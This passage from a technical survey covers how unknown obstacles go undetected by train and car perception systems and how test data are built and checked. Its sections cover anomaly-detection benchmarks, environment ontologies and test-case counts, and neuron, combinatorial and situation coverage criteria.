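| Yan and Elger, with extra text prompts | Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | 75.0 | 11.2 | not reported |
| Yan and Elger, with extra text prompts | RoadObstacle21, 30 public images | 93.2 | 0.4 | not reported |
| Varghese and colleagues | RoadObstacle21, secret test set | 51.3 | 3.8 | 43.2 |
| Varghese and colleagues | Lost and Found | 71.5 | 3.2 | 49.6 |
| Varghese and colleagues | RoadAnomaly21 | 14.6 | 69.7 | 5.4 |
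| Rai and colleagues (CC-SAM2) | Lost and Found | 57.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| Rai and colleagues (CC-SAM2) | AsRO | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

The two results for RoadObstacle21 are not comparable, because the 30 public images seem much easier. The simple softmax score reaches an average precision of 43% on them and 16% on the secret test set. The poor result on RoadAnomaly21 is expected, since many of its objects are not on the road.

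An F1 score between 43% and 50% is real progress for a method without any special training, since the best comparable method reached 9% on RoadObstacle21. This performance is still far from the miss rates of 2% to 4% per channel that the freight-train risk model assumes. The three papers also do not report how long their methods take to process an image, which matters because the methods run one or two large networks on every frame.

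### Detectors prompted with free text

CLIP can also replace the fixed class list. A free-text detector computes a vector for each candidate box and for each phrase the user types, then reports the boxes whose vectors are close to that of a phrase. Developers can add the phrase "mattress" without retraining the detector.

They still have to think of the word. A vague phrase such as "an unexpected object on the road" would avoid this problem if it worked reliably. Yan and Elger tested such phrases in their CLIP check. Average precision rose from 67% to 75% on the Lost and Found images but changed by less than half a point on the other four test sets, and FPR95 stayed the same on all five. One explanation is that "unexpected" describes a relation between an object and its surroundings, while CLIP receives only a small piece of the image.

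### A bicycle on the rails

A large vision-language model can process the whole scene and answer questions about it. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with a conventional detector for driverless trains. The detector and a tracking program write a log of the objects in each frame. The language model receives selected frames, the log and a question, and has to describe the scene, assess the risk and recommend an action.

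In one example, a bicycle lay across the left rail. The detector reported "No objects" in all 20 frames, but the language model described the bicycle and called for immediate intervention. Zhang and colleagues present this as detection of an unknown object without special training.

The model had a lot of help. When more than 80% of the log entries are empty, the system adds text to the prompt warning that the detector is unreliable and instructing the model to ignore the detector's "No objects" output. The warning also lists bicycles first among examples of what the detector often misses. The model was also asked what event was occurring on the tracks, which implies that there was one.

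A good detector also produces an empty log on a clear track, so the warning would appear during much of an ordinary journey. It matters how often the model then reports an obstacle that isn't there, but Zhang and colleagues do not measure this, or how many real obstacles of this kind the model finds. They describe the bicycle as an extreme case and a stress test. The warning does not appear if the detector misses a bicycle on the rails but reports people on a platform, because the log is then not empty.

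The paper does measure how well the system answers multiple-choice questions about railway videos:

| Language model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with detector and log | Tokens per second, alone | Tokens per second, with detector and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 67.2% | 75.4% | 5.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.4% | 84.9% | 6.0 | 10.3 |

The videos show safety-critical events such as people entering the tracks and signals changing. Accuracy is the share of all these questions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often unknown obstacles are detected. Another language model wrote the questions and answers, but people checked all those about videos. The log can also reduce accuracy. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell to 60.5% when the log came from a detector with no railway training, which supports telling the model when to distrust the log.

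The system is too slow to trigger an emergency brake. The answer about the bicycle has about 100 words, so it needs at least 100 tokens, the pieces of words that the model produces. At the speeds in the table, which include the time for the whole system, that takes between 6 and 10 seconds, during which a train at 120 km/h travels about 200 to 320 metres. A shorter answer would save some of this time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that delay may prevent direct use on trains. The description could be more useful to a remote operator who has to judge an alarm while the train is already braking.

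### Litter, plants and false alarms

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an object is, not how dangerous it is. A plastic bag can trigger an alarm just as a rock can, since both can be unfamiliar, stand out from the ground and pass the depth check. On a railway, weeds between the sleepers, litter and fresh ballast would probably cause false alarms too. The lidar checks described earlier have the same problem with grass and bags, so combining the two methods would not remove these alarms.

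Benchmarks understate how serious false alarms are because most of their images contain an obstacle, whereas a train may travel for many hours without meeting one. At ten frames per second, one false alarm in 10,000 images would amount to one about every 17 minutes. A useful test would include long journeys on clear track and report false alarms per hour or per kilometre.

### Small objects at braking distance

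The table shows how large an object one metre wide and one metre high appears in the image at a train's stopping distance. The sizes are calculated for a camera image 2,048 pixels wide that covers an angle of 50 degrees.

| Speed | Braking distance | Pixels covered by the object |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 34 m | 4,200 |
| 60 km/h | 198 m | 120 |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 8 |

At 60 km/h, the filter used by Varghese and colleagues would discard this object because it covers fewer than 200 pixels. Rai and colleagues removed obstacles below 225 pixels from Lost and Found and SOS before testing, although they note that very small obstacles are frequent in all their datasets. Their results therefore do not cover the distances at which a faster train would have to react. A lens with four times the focal length would increase the object's size at 794 metres from 8 pixels to about 120, but give a much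 narrower view.

### Unknown objects that people chose

Nekrasov and colleagues placed the objects themselves in 68 of STU's 70 sequences. Two people watched for traffic on a quiet road while a third put down the object and a fourth drove past. The team chose objects that do not occur in the training data. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but a railway cannot infer from the share of these objects a method finds how many of the objects on its own tracks the method would find. That depends on what falls off trains, blows onto the line or gets left there, and how often.

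Withholding existing labels is an easier way to obtain unknown objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, treats the categories "other-structure" and "other-object" in an existing lidar dataset as unknown. Here too, someone had recorded and labelled the objects before the test.

The meaning of "unknown" is also unclear when a method uses CLIP and SAM 2. Both networks learned from huge image collections that almost certainly include buckets, chairs and stuffed toys. These objects are unknown to a network trained on 19 street classes, but detecting them well does not show that the method would also find objects absent from the larger collections.

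*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on city streets and proposes one with more varied weather, scenes and objects. More variety makes a test harder but does not show which kinds of object are still missing. To find that out, developers need a description of what can occur on the line, made independently of the images they have.

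## Describing the environment in an ontology

An environment ontology is a machine-readable description of what a detector may encounter in its ODD: the objects, the weather, the light, the track layout and the ways these can combine. Developers can write one before testing the detector and use it to find gaps in the test data, which is its main use against missed detections. For example, if the ontology includes both crouching people and dusk, a program can search the labelled test images for crouching people at dusk and report if there are none.

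Some gaps concern things that everybody knows about. For example, the design of Uber's test car in Tempe did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. A written description of the environment gives people outside the development team a chance to notice such an omission before a crash.

The train-sign monitor also relies on written knowledge, but it checks only the geometry of a signal inside a box that the detector has reported. An environment ontology describes the whole yard, including objects that the detector has never reported.

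### Entities, properties and constraints

Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing in the Context*, quote a common definition of an ontology: "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". "Formal" means that a computer can read it, and "shared" means that several people have agreed on the vocabulary. An ontology for a shunting yard could contain:

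- Entities, such as people, wagons and signals. They form a hierarchy, in which a shunter is a kind of person.
- Properties of these entities, such as distance or posture.
- Value classes, which divide each property into categories or ranges, such as "crouching" or "15 to 34 metres".
- Relations between entities. A wagon stands on a track, for example, or hides a person.
- Logical constraints, which exclude impossible combinations. One signal cannot show "stop" and "track free" at the same time.

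*Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving* (Guneshka, 2022) separates general knowledge from facts about one situation. For example, "a signal has a state" is general knowledge, and "signal 17 shows stop" is a fact about one situation. A program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from both and find contradictions, such as a signal with two states, but it cannot find an entity that nobody entered. Many ontology languages treat a missing statement as unknown, so leaving out mattresses does not imply that yards have none. A test generator, however, has to treat the ontology as complete, because it can only combine the values listed there.

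### Layers for roads and shunting yards

A long list of entities is hard to check for omissions. Many road engineers therefore sort them with the six-layer model, which Scholtes and colleagues published in 2021. In *Knowledge-Based Approach to Generate Scenarios for Testing Highly Automated On-Sight Train Operations*, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon use a railway version with a seventh layer for the shunting order.

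| Layer | Road | Shunting yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network, signs and traffic lights | Tracks and signals |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Stationary objects |
| 3 | Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Temporary changes, such as a fallen tree |
| 4 | Vehicles, people and other movable objects | Wagons, people and other movable objects |
| 5 | Weather and light | Weather, light and ground conditions |
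| 6 | Digital information | Position signals, digital maps, transmitted signal states |
| 7 | None | Shunting order, with route and speeds |

An object can change layers. A tree beside the track belongs to layer 2 but moves to layer 3 if it falls onto the rails. Wagons normally belong to layer 4, but Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon count a derailed one as a temporary change. The shunting order helps to fill the other layers, since an order to collect wagons implies that the scene contains wagons and perhaps staff next to them.

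### Wiesbrock's railway model

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) replaces the layers with areas that can influence one another. The model centres on the clearance gauge, the space around the track that must stay free for the train.

A track in this model has a category (urban, regional, freight or high-speed) and consists of three to seven parts. Each part has a length class, a curvature class and a direction, left or right. The model leaves out gradients. Signals come in four types with several states each, and three of the four types occur in any one scene. Each signal's position consists of its distance along the track, its distance to the side and its height. Roads cross the track, and stations and woods stand beside it. For the weather, Wiesbrock starts with rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. He then adds season, time of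 day and temperature, because each affects several of the others.

The moving objects in the model are the train and two cars on two crossing roads. Wiesbrock leaves the reader to add pedestrians and calls the model rudimentary. His motivating example is obstacle detection, yet test cases generated from the published model would never include a person on the track. The model demonstrates a method but is far from a usable inventory of a railway.

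The ontology's rule on snow also differs between versions: one forbids snowfall when the temperature is "warm" or "hot", and a later one also forbids it when the temperature is "chilly". Snow can fall a few degrees above freezing. If "chilly" includes such temperatures, the later rule removes every test with wet snow, which sticks to lenses and signals. A mistaken constraint like this is harder to notice than a missing entity, because "snowfall" and "chilly" both still appear in the ontology.

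### How value classes create test cases

The value classes of a property must not overlap, and together they must cover every value that can occur. Every situation s then has exactly one value for each of the k properties in the ontology:

c(s) = (v₁, v₂, …, v_k).

Wiesbrock calls two situations equivalent if they agree in all these values. Each group of equivalent situations is an abstract test case. If property i has nᵢ value classes, the number of abstract test cases is

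N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k,

minus the combinations that the constraints exclude. One abstract test case might be "a standing person 34 to 60 metres ahead, in rain, at night", with a value for each remaining property. It leaves the exact distance and the person's clothes open, so many different images can realise it.

### A shunting yard in 10,368 cases

The following example describes one object in front of a shunting locomotive, up to 100 metres away. All values are invented.

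| Property | Value classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Standing person; crouching or lying person; rail vehicle; road vehicle; animal; tree or branch; drag shoe; other obstacle | 8 |
| Distance | Under 15 m; 15 to 34 m; 34 to 60 m; 60 to 100 m | 4 |
| Weather | Dry; rain; snowfall; fog | 4 |
| Light | Daylight; twilight; night | 3 |
| Occlusion | Less than 10% hidden; 10% to 50%; more than 50% | 3 |
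| Position | On the train's track; beside it but inside the clearance gauge; outside the gauge | 3 |
| Background | Open ground; parked wagons; anything else | 3 |

A drag shoe is a metal wedge that staff place on a rail to stop a wagon. The boundary at 34 metres is the braking distance from 25 km/h, so it separates objects the train can still stop for from those it can't. The number of combinations is

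8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 10,368.

Tests for false alarms also need scenes without an object. Distance, occlusion and position don't apply to these scenes, so only weather, light and background vary, which adds 36 cases.

Rain and fog can occur together, so developers need a rule for classifying the mixture, for example by counting it as fog. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon avoid the ambiguity by giving each scenario exactly one environmental condition.

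Some combinations are impossible. A rail vehicle on the train's own track cannot be both less than 15 metres ahead and more than half hidden, because whatever hid it would itself be an obstacle. Excluding this combination removes 36 of the 10,368 cases.

Other exclusions look reasonable but would remove situations that do occur. A rule that rail vehicles are never beside the track but inside the clearance gauge would remove 432 cases, including derailed wagons and wagons parked too close to a junction. A developer might also delete every object 60 to 100 metres away in dense fog, reasoning that no camera could show it, but the test should check that the train slows down in these conditions.

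### How fine the classes should be

Wiesbrock relies on the uniformity hypothesis, under which developers should keep dividing a class until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two samples from it. If a detector misses 1% of people in high-visibility vests but 20% of people in dark clothes, at the same distance and in the same light, the class "standing person" is too coarse. Adding a clothing property with three values would triple the cases for both types of person, raising the total from 10,368 to 15,552.

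In Wiesbrock's example, a system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about once in 100 million, so the system seems to meet a limit of that size. But it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Developers can test for this only if the ontology has a property for skin colour.

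Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly carry out such a refinement systematically with realistic resources. The refinement needed also depends on the detector. After retraining, the detector may no longer have trouble with dark clothes but may miss people carrying ladders, so the old classes can be too coarse.

A single class for closed lanes would probably be too coarse for Waymo's cars, because it would cover ramp signs, rows of cones and rolling police roadblocks.

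### Where the entries come from

Carmakers can extract many situations from recorded drives, but railways have few recordings. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon therefore begin with documents, which for a German shunting yard are the operating rules, the signal book and the regulations on railway construction and operation. These describe how the yard should work, including its signals, tracks, permitted speeds and staff duties.

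They take examples of what goes wrong from the reports and open incident data of the German accident investigation agency. These sources contain real failures that a rule book would omit, but they are biased towards events serious enough to be investigated. A mattress that a driver noticed in time and had removed may not be recorded. Their other sources are experts, their own recordings and small public datasets. The procedure was still theoretical when they published it, and they had not yet decided whether an ontology was the best format.

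Expert lists can be more systematic than brainstorming. CV-HAZOP is a hazard checklist for computer vision, based on a method engineers developed for chemical plants. Experts list the parts involved in forming an image, such as the light source, air, object and camera, and the properties of each. They combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". "Less" transparent air suggests fog or smoke, and "more" light sources could suggest reflections that resemble signal lamps. This leads them to hazards they would not have recalled from experience, but they still choose the properties and decide which combinations matter.

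Research on corner cases, meaning rare or never considered situations, offers another checklist. Guneshka adopts five levels from Breitenstein and colleagues, here with examples from a railway:

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Errors in the image data | A dead pixel |
| Domain | The general appearance | A yard under deep snow |
| Object | An unknown object | A mattress |
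| Scene | The place or number of known objects | A car between the rails |
| Scenario | A pattern over time | A person stepping out from behind a moving wagon |

Bogdoll and colleagues designed a master ontology for corner cases on the road. According to Zipfl and colleagues, it can model any such scenario found in the research literature. That range is broad but limited to published cases. Guneshka, whose thesis Bogdoll advised, built a template that also lets users combine existing scenarios into new ones. Testing at the object level still requires choosing a particular unknown object, which the developers then know about.

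### Can an ontology be complete?

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon aim for a high degree of completeness, and Wiesbrock's statistics assume an ontology that covers the whole ODD. Completeness is easy to achieve in a narrow sense. In the shunting-yard example, the value "other obstacle" covers every unforeseen object, so a mattress on the track falls into one of the 10,368 cases. But a plastic bag and a steel beam fall into the same class, so a test with the beam counts as a test of the case that contains the mattress, although a detector could easily find one and miss the other.

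An ontology can divide the class "other obstacle" by general properties, without naming any object. Three sizes, three kinds of material and two states of motion (moving or stationary) give 18 types. With the seven named types, this makes 25 and raises the total to 32,400 cases. The mattress is then classed as a large, soft, stationary obstacle, so a test with a rolled-up tarpaulin provides some evidence about it, although colour and shape could still make a difference.

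Railway engineers already describe obstacles in a similar way. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), written by railway companies and suppliers for the Europe's Rail research programme, requires a driverless train to estimate an object's location and volume, but not necessarily its type. The document notes that there is no generally accepted definition of an obstacle and uses a minimum size of about 50 by 50 centimetres. A drag shoe is narrower than that, so a minimum size can exclude a real hazard.

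The general properties can also have gaps. Smoke has a size and a motion, but neither property describes its lack of a clear outline. The positions in the shunting-yard example don't include height, so a branch hanging in front of the windscreen belongs to the same class as one lying between the rails. In both cases the ontology can classify the object but omits the property that makes it hard to detect.

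More experts help only if they notice different things. Specialists who trained with the same rule books and read the same accident reports are likely to overlook the same hazards, so their agreement is weak evidence of completeness. Practical limits also affect what a group includes. The Europe's Rail group prioritised 59 use cases and merged them into 21. To be selected, a use case had to be feasible in the first phase of the programme. Contributions from two other parts of the programme missed the deadline, and the group reviewed one of them only briefly. The document is a list of use cases and isn't presented as a complete ontology, but a team compiling an ontology would face similar deadlines.

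Adding detail soon makes the number of cases unmanageable. Ten further properties with two values each would turn 10,368 cases into 10.6 million. A second object has a similar effect. Weather and light are common to the whole scene and have 12 combinations, while the other properties describe the object and have 864. Two objects can therefore occur in

12 × (864 × 865 ÷ 2) = 4,484,160

combinations, if their order doesn't matter. A person partly hidden by a wagon is an ordinary sight in a shunting yard, so developers cannot simply leave out scenes with two objects. Wiesbrock's tracks grow even faster. If length and curvature had four classes each, every part of a track would have 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 descriptions, and tracks with three to seven parts would have about 35 billion.

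### Extending the ontology from operation

Incidents can show where an ontology needs revision. If no existing value fits the incident, the developers add an entity or a property. If the incident fits an existing case that the detector had passed in tests, they have reason to subdivide that case. After the Zoox recall over people lying beside a stopped vehicle, for example, an ontology that described people only by their distance would need a property for posture and a value for "right beside the vehicle".

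Trains could supply such reports automatically. In one use case in the Europe's Rail document, a train that detects an animal or another object near the track reports it to the infrastructure manager, even if it doesn't have to brake. This would record many harmless encounters that are missing from accident files. But a train cannot report an object it has missed, so the records would have the least data on the objects that most need adding to the ontology. Another use case in the document covers unusual impacts, which could reveal some missed objects after the train has hit them. Track inspections and staff reports could reveal others earlier.

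Developers can also derive the operating conditions from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method with the following steps:

1. Each recorded state becomes a point xᵢ, whose coordinates are parameters such as speed and altitude.
2. A bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) measures how close any other state x is to this point. It is 1 at the point itself and approaches 0 far away.
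3. The program combines the values for all N points: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
4. If a state that is known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the program narrows the functions around it until the score is low enough.
5. A state counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The program sets the threshold with valid states it has held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of such states.

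If two recorded points give a new state the values 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state can then count as inside the ODD even if neither point would have been enough on its own. Developers can repeat the calculation whenever new data arrive.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs were already known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the permitted share of wrong exclusions set to 10%, it recognised only 59% (vertical) and 46% (horizontal) of the test states inside the ODD. The 10% applies to states that resemble the recordings, and many test states came from parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

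The method therefore leaves out valid conditions that are missing from the data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it also keeps unsafe conditions that the data contain, because it measures how well the records cover a condition, not whether the system handles it safely. Unknown objects pose a more basic problem, because somebody has to choose the parameters before recording starts. If the records contain speed, temperature and visibility but no description of objects, no amount of data will make the method include an object such as a mattress.

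Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert descriptions, and developers can check each against the other. Conditions that the experts list but the records lack show where to collect more data. If the records contain a condition that the experts excluded, this suggests that a constraint is faulty. For example, a single reliable record of snowfall at 2 °C would refute a rule that forbids snow above freezing, and the developers could then restore the test cases the rule had removed.

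## Coverage criteria for perception tests

Even the simplified shunting-yard ontology has 10,368 combinations for one object and about 4.5 million for two. Developers can test only a small part of them, so they need a coverage criterion, a rule for which cases a test set must contain to count as complete. Coverage is the share of the required cases that the test set contains. It helps developers find misses only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more of them.

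### Why code coverage says little

Engineers who test conventional software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that ran during the tests. A branch that never ran may contain a fault that the tests could not reveal, so low coverage is a useful warning.

A neural network has few such branches. Its code multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every image, so a single photograph of an empty track runs nearly all of it. Whether the network detects a person depends on the values it learned in training, which the code loads as data. *TensorFuzz* (2018) also states that coverage methods for ordinary programs do not transfer straightforwardly to neural networks. Code coverage remains useful for the conventional parts of a perception system, such as the certificate checker in the Düsseldorf monitor.

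### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons, the units that compute its activations, that at least one test image activates above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test image x) ÷ (number of all neurons).

Here out(n, x) is the neuron's activation for image x, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer. By analogy with code coverage, if no test image activates a neuron, the tests may have missed part of the network's behaviour. Coverage can also be improved, since all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, together activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

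Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured it in eight networks at four thresholds. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Researchers have since proposed many variants. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare the first five in this table:

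| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection | Sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach, with k sections per neuron |
| Neuron boundary | Neurons pushed above or below their training range |
| Strong activation | Neurons pushed above their training range |
| Top-k | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image |
| Neural MC/DC | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers where a change in the first affects the second |
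| Surprise coverage | How widely the tests vary in their distance from the training activations |

The boundary criteria use the same activation ranges as some out-of-distribution monitors, so they too respond to unfamiliar images rather than to misses.

### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this with six image classifiers and two networks that compute a steering angle. They counted a fault whenever an adversarial attack succeeded, that is, when a small, deliberate change to an image made the network give a wrong answer. They modified two standard attack methods by adding a term that spreads activation more evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. They used these to generate 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images, and calculated how coverage correlated with the share of successful attacks.

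Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, both for the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

Part of the negative effect may come from the method. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without the added term, 53% when it had a weight of 1, and 35% at the highest weight. Because changes to the image must serve both the term and the attack, some decline would be likely even if coverage itself had no influence. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation, and they warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation.

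*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that, in earlier studies with results more favourable to coverage criteria, high-coverage tests found many faults probably because the tests came from a search for adversarial images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's robustness had little correlation with the coverage its tests achieved.

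None of the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested returns a list of objects, so their results are only indirect evidence about missed objects. A developer who selects images by coverage might also discard images of objects that the detector misses. If a detector treats a mattress on the track as background, the image may activate nearly the same neurons as an image of the empty track, so adding it would barely raise coverage. Traffic signs that Rahman and colleagues' detector missed did produce strong activations, but signs that the detector found in other images may already have activated the same neurons, in which case the missed signs would not raise coverage either.

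### A successor without thresholds

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues answered some of the criticism with a new criterion, neural coverage (NLC). It has no threshold and takes account of how neurons vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j, including i = j) ÷ m²,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of their activations over the test set. For i = j this is the variance of a single neuron. The value for the network is the sum over its layers.

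Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that this value can fall when developers add tests. Suppose two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still contains the first two images.

Yuan and colleagues keep the value from falling by ignoring any image that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the images with ±10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no upper limit, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

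The evidence that NLC is better at finding faults is also disputed. Yuan and colleagues checked which criteria gave adversarial images higher coverage than ordinary test images, assuming that a good criterion must do so. Kim and colleagues reject this assumption because a test set made up only of extreme cases may reveal many faults but leave most ordinary situations untested, and so should have low coverage. On this view, coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, and developers have to measure the ability to reveal faults directly.

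### Covering pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial coverage uses the ontology instead of the network's activations. It requires every combination of values for any two (all pairs) or any three (all triples) of the seven shunting-yard properties, rather than for all seven together. One such pair is "crouching or lying person" with "twilight".

| Requirement | Cases to cover | Fewest possible scenes | Share of the 10,368 combinations |
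|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 28 | 8 | 0.08% |
| All pairs | 326 | 32 | 0.3% |
| All triples | 2,060 | 128 | 1.2% |
| Every combination | 10,368 | 10,368 | 100% |

A few scenes can cover many pairs because each scene has one value for each property and so contains 21 pairs. Covering all pairs takes at least 8 × 4 = 32 scenes, since each of the eight object types has to appear at each of the four distances. Covering all triples takes at least 8 × 4 × 4 = 128, because each of these 32 pairs must also appear in all four kinds of weather. Extra detail requires few extra scenes. For example, ten more two-value properties would multiply the number of combinations by about a thousand but leave the lower limit for all pairs at 32.

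All-pairs testing works well for misses that depend on one or two properties. The invented detector described at the beginning found only 2 of 20 people who crouched at dusk, so one typical scene of this kind would have a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The scene would not identify the cause, because it also contains 20 other pairs. Developers would have to repeat it, changing one value at a time.

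Tests can fail to reveal a miss that requires three conditions. Thirty-two scenes contain at most 32 of the 128 triples of object type, distance and weather, so at least three quarters of the triples remain untested, possibly including a crouching person 34 to 60 metres away in snowfall. If the miss also requires darkness, the scenes are even less likely to reveal it, since they contain at most a twelfth of the 384 combinations of the four properties. Mild difficulties can add up, so a detector may cope with any two of snow, distance and a crouching posture, but not with all three.

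Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that, in practice, coverage arguments for automated driving usually consider one to three factors at a time.

The most encouraging evidence for combinatorial coverage concerns a variant called input domain coverage. A neural network learns to summarise each image in a few numbers, and the criterion counts combinations of value ranges for these numbers. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. Their result supports combinatorial coverage in principle, but it does not test hand-written properties such as posture and weather. Learned features also have drawbacks in the search for misses. They often have no clear meaning, so a gap in coverage may not correspond to a scene that someone can photograph. They also may not represent types of object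 that are absent from the training images.

### Giving important combinations more images

All-pairs testing requires only one image for each pair of parameter values. If a detector misses a crouching person in 20% of images at a certain distance, one image has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem. Ten independent images would raise the chance to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Weighted projection coverage, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018, can require such repetition. To project a test set onto k properties means to sort its images by these properties and ignore the others. Experts assign weights that express how important the value combinations are. For full coverage, every choice of k properties and every combination c of their values must satisfy

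number of test images with c ≥ weight of c.

With k = 2 and all weights equal to 1, this is all-pairs testing. If the experts give a weight of 10 to crouching people at each of the four distances and leave all other weights at 1, the test set needs at least 4 × 10 images of crouching people and 7 × 4 images of the other object types, or 68 in total instead of 32.

The extra images help only if they differ in ways that matter to the detector. Ten neighbouring frames of the same person would satisfy the weight but provide little more information than one. The weights also reflect what the experts already consider dangerous, so they do little to uncover weaknesses the experts do not suspect.

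### Relations between objects

Lists of properties are awkward for scenes with a varying number of objects. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph instead. Each road user is a node, and an edge records that one follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction. To keep the graph small, their program leaves out relations that others already imply. For three cars in a row, it stores only the relations between direct neighbours.

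The program then searches the graph for hand-made patterns, such as two cars in one lane with a third beside them, and calculates the share of road users they cover. A second method converts each graph into a list of numbers so that similar scenes lie close together and unusual ones stand out. Mühlenstädt and Bause tried both methods on recorded and simulated traffic.

This could help with misses caused by the arrangement of a scene, such as a person partly hidden by a wagon, but the graph edges follow the lanes on the map and do not record what the camera can capture. A version for detector tests would need relations such as "hides" or "stands in front of a similar background".

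### Situation coverage and camera faults

In a 2015 University of York report, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae introduced situation coverage, a criterion for testing autonomous robots. It counts the external circumstances a system has to deal with. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) describes its grid form, in which each cell is one combination of conditions such as lighting, obstacles and the presence of people. Developers test the system in these cells and look for empty ones to find gaps.

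Shahbeigi and colleagues apply the grid to something that an ontology of the surroundings can easily omit, the condition of the camera. They proceed in three stages:

1. They start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade a car's camera and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each factor two or three states, such as no scratch, a tolerable scratch and a scratch that impairs detection, and note which factors tend to occur together.
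2. They sort the factors into five groups and list the possible combinations within each group.
3. They attach a safety requirement to each combination. For example, at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find pedestrians on or near it under the camera conditions in a given row.

| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | Misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 |
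| Change over time | Ageing electronics, dirt inside the camera | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, a displaced camera | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Windscreen distortion, unstable power supply | 24 |

The five grids have 252 cells in total. Combining all the groups would give more than 80 million, so keeping them separate makes the task manageable. However, no cell then requires a scratched lens in low light, because scratches and light belong to different groups. A scratch that is harmless by day may scatter the light of a lamp at night and hide a person standing beside the lamp. An all-pairs criterion across the groups would include this combination with little extra testing.

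The choice of factors leaves other gaps. Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude faults that only reduce the frame rate or drop frames, since these do not alter the content of an image. A person can still go undetected if the frames showing them are missing. The original list also omits unusual effects such as ghost images from reflections.

The grid describes the camera but not the object, so it has to be combined with an ontology. Testing all 252 camera conditions with all 10,368 shunting-yard combinations would take about 2.6 million scenes. The York study is a position paper without experiments, and its expert consultation is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence on whether covering more cells of the grid reveals more missed objects.

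### Aviation's first step: realistic proportions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but its 2024 guidance does not specify how to measure either. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center propose a two-step loop. Developers first check whether values occur in realistic proportions, then whether all relevant combinations occur, and they add data whenever a check fails. The order matters because data added to correct the proportions also change which combinations are present.

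Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, demonstrate the first step on neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For each parameter they choose a target distribution P, divide its range into bins and compare P with the distribution Q of the data. They use two measures:

D = sum of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)) over all bins x,

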